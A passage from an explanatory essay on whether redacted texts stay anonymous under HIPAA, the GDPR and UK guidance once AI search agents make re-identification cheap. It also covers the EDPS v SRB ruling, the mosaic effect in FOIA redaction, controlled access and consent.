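It is harder to say whether the list covers the patient's job, because the last item is a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Her job arguably falls under it if she is the only person in her state who makes glass eyes, but probably doesn't if a dozen people do, even though being hit by a parade float still singles her out among them.

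The remaining condition is actual knowledge. One official example, according to Mondaq, is a patient who is the former president of a state university. The condition also determines whether a hospital has to redact details in free text, such as a doctor's notes. If the employee preparing the glass-eye maker's record has read about her accident in the newspaper, the paragraph fails the condition. If nobody at the hospital has read about it, the paragraph may pass, although a stranger could find her just as easily either way.

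A hospital may also know about the experiments with search agents. In its 2012 *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, the US health department (HHS) takes the view that knowing about re-identification studies doesn't by itself amount to actual knowledge. HHS still lists the guidance as final, though it lacks the force of law. The position was reasonable when re-identification took a specialist, but it is hard to defend now that an attempt can cost a few dollars.

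An expert using Expert Determination should catch the paragraph, since anyone who searched for the accident would see the problem. But HIPAA doesn't define a "very small" risk numerically, and the result depends on whether the expert tests the text against current tools. Both methods leave some risk even when a hospital applies them properly. In the experiment on NYU Langone's notes, for example, a small model could still often predict a patient's borough after researchers removed the listed identifiers.

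### The European and British tests

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a text is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if nobody can identify that person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The most detailed current explanation of this test is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion, and the public could comment until 30 October.

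In the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. If many people in a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, the combination identifies that person.

The "means" of identifying someone range from a web search to hiring an investigator. A method doesn't count if it is impossible, takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, or is prohibited by a law that deters people in practice. The remaining risk must be insignificant but need not be zero. The EDPB warns publishers not to rely on an attacker's apparent lack of motive. It also expects AI agents to make gathering public information about a person faster and cheaper, which could greatly expand the means reasonably likely to be used.

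The board proposes three checks:

1. **No Record Isolation:** no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
2. **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person.
3. **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about one person.

The glass-eye maker's paragraph fails the first check, because no other patient's record is likely to contain the same job and accident. Most detailed interviews and clinical notes will fail it too. A unique record can still be anonymous if nothing links it to a person, but this paragraph also fails the second check, because the newspaper story connects it to her name. If the hospital published the paragraph, it would be publishing personal data.

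A collection is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. *AgentDoxx* repeatedly traced 43 of Anthropic's 1,250 interviews to particular people. If even a few of those matches are right, the whole collection contains personal data by this standard, unless someone handles the traceable interviews separately. The EDPB makes an allowance for attackers who can't tell which of their guesses are right. In its example, someone correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell whose it is. Search agents weaken this defence when they rate their own confidence, because those ratings often identify the right names.

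The UK also uses the "reasonably likely" wording. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO, the British regulator, recommends starting with a "motivated intruder" test of whether someone who wanted to identify a person could do it. The law firm Boyes Turner describes this intruder as reasonably competent, with internet access and a willingness to question people who know the person. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2021), the intruder has no special hacking skills and doesn't resort to burglary.

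Such an intruder could search for the parade accident or phone the local newspaper to ask about it, so the paragraph fails this test too. The intruder can also do more now than in 2021, even though the test hasn't changed, because an ordinary person can have an AI agent do work that used to take an experienced investigator.

The British guidance covers free text as well as tables. The regulator takes it into account when investigating, although it isn't a statutory code (ICO, *About this guidance*, 2025). The guidance dates from March 2025 and is under review because Parliament changed data protection law that June.

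### Anonymous for one reader but not another

A hospital may know which patient a record describes when the researcher who receives it does not. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), better known as *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether such data are personal for the recipient.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017, it put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution, a rescue procedure that replaces ordinary insolvency. It then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that the SRB hadn't told them about this.

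On 4 September 2025, the court reached three conclusions:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient.
- The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte. That duty applied when it collected the comments, and at that point it knew who had written them.

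The court didn't need to decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone, because the SRB's duty was the same either way. It sent the case back to the EU's General Court.

Interviews are full of opinions, so a publisher can't argue that a transcript isn't about the speaker. The only question is whether someone can identify the speaker. The second conclusion helps a hospital that sends records to one research institute, but not a hospital that puts them online. In an earlier case that the EDPB cites, the court judged a press release by what investigative journalists could discover from it, because journalists were its intended readers. Anyone can read a text on the open web, so it has to stay anonymous even to a reader with a search agent.

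Even the research institute might not benefit in the glass-eye maker's case. Its staff don't have the hospital's patient list, but they can read the newspaper, so the paragraph is probably personal data for them too.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this recipient-by-recipient test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it didn't match the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the definition. The member states' negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

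The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so final negotiations could not begin. Marina Kaljurand, who is helping to draft that position, also opposes changing the definition of personal data, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026). The change therefore looks unlikely to pass. The court's ruling stands in any case, so coded data can still be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone.

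### How much inference should count

Some argue that cheap inference has turned most detailed text into personal data. Their best argument is the legal test, which depends on cost, time and available technology. Lermen and colleagues paid only a few dollars per profile, which is hardly a disproportionate effort. People can also attack a published text again whenever a better model comes out. The EDPB accepts that anonymous text can become personal data again.

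On this view, classing a redacted text as personal data is also less of a burden than it sounds. The GDPR lets publishers release personal data but requires them to have a legal basis, tell people what is happening and respect their rights.

The other side objects that nearly any text could identify someone if a reader had enough other information. If that possibility alone ruled out anonymity, almost nothing would be anonymous, and a hospital would gain little legally from redacting its notes well. Researchers might then never see notes that could have revealed a drug's side effects. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) accuses regulators of interpreting the GDPR into a "law of everything". The law firm Skadden's *In a Landmark Decision, EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not* (2025) welcomes *EDPS v SRB* because it focuses on how likely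 re-identification is in practice. The British regulator also distinguishes what is reasonably likely from what is merely conceivable.

The experiments give this side some support. With a small model, the *AgentDoxx* researchers could not reliably trace the vast majority of Anthropic's interviews.

Both sides accept that a purely theoretical risk doesn't count, so they mostly disagree about how often a real attacker would succeed. The success rate varies from text to text, and a publisher can measure it. A short comment by someone with no online presence may well be anonymous. A low average success rate isn't enough to make a large, open collection of detailed interviews anonymous, because the EU standard protects each person in it. The publisher of such a collection should treat it as personal data unless a serious attack shows otherwise.

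### Harmless pieces and government secrets

Officials who release public records face a similar problem, which the ICO calls the mosaic or jigsaw effect. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. In an EDPB example, a company announces that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that five of its six engineers form a team costing €480,000. Neither document gives anyone's pay, but together they show that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

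US agencies have long used this reasoning to withhold records. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers in MKUltra, its Cold War mind-control programme, and the institutions where some of them had worked. The institution was a quasi-identifier because someone who knew the field could have used it to work out a researcher's name.

Language models strengthen the mosaic argument because they can compare far more documents than an analyst can. But the argument has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could help reveal a secret when combined with others. An agency should at least be able to explain which other facts someone would need and what secret the combination would reveal. It could test the claim by giving a model the document along with everything already public. This wouldn't settle every case, because a foreign intelligence service may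 have information that the public doesn't.

The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, warns that the government might withhold even more information as a result.

A redaction tool can hide more harmless sentences than sensitive ones. If 500 of 10,000 sentences are sensitive, and a tool catches 90% of those but also hides 5% of the harmless ones, it hides 450 sentences correctly and 475 by mistake. A requester can't read the hidden text, and so can't easily tell which redactions to challenge. Officials also have an incentive to accept unnecessary redactions, because exposing a victim's name causes a scandal, as it did with the Epstein files, while hiding a harmless sentence rarely does.

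The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. To check that an AI tool meets this requirement, an agency would have to review a random sample of the text the tool redacted as well as the exempt text it missed.

### Controlled access and consent

If a text is too revealing to publish, its owner can still let selected people use it. Under a typical controlled-access scheme, researchers apply with a specific project, sign an agreement and work on the owner's computers. They can't download the text, and staff check their results before releasing them. The owner can also end access, which is impossible once a file is public.

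The draft EU guidelines give an example of how this can help make data anonymous. A research institute holds a table of patients with their sex, year of birth and partial postcode. It has deleted the original records, and strong security prevents its staff from making copies. The institute still assumes that the table could leak, but concludes that a leak is very unlikely to reach anyone who knows that a particular person is in the table, and that nobody else could connect a row to a patient.

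The same controls would do less for the glass-eye maker, because even a reader who doesn't know her could find her. A researcher could remember the parade float and look it up at home. An agreement not to do so is useful, but the EDPB doesn't consider a contractual ban equivalent to a legal one, only a supplement to technical measures. The hospital should therefore treat her paragraph as personal data even in a secure system, where far fewer people will see it.

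Controlled access also has drawbacks. Applications take time, outsiders find it harder to check published results, and a journalist or independent researcher may not qualify. Where readers don't need the full text, the owner can publish statistics or a summary instead, if the owner checks them for combinations like the engineers' salaries.

A publisher can also ask the people concerned for consent. Consent can provide a legal basis for releasing a text, but it doesn't make the text anonymous. Anthropic relied on consent when it defended the release of its interviews, though participants may not have realised how easily an agent could identify some of them.

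A better procedure would be to show each participant the redacted transcript and what a search agent found from it, then let them delete passages or refuse. The publisher should also explain that later models may find more. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time, but others may already have copies by then. A participant also can't consent on behalf of the people they mention, such as a colleague whose work they criticised.
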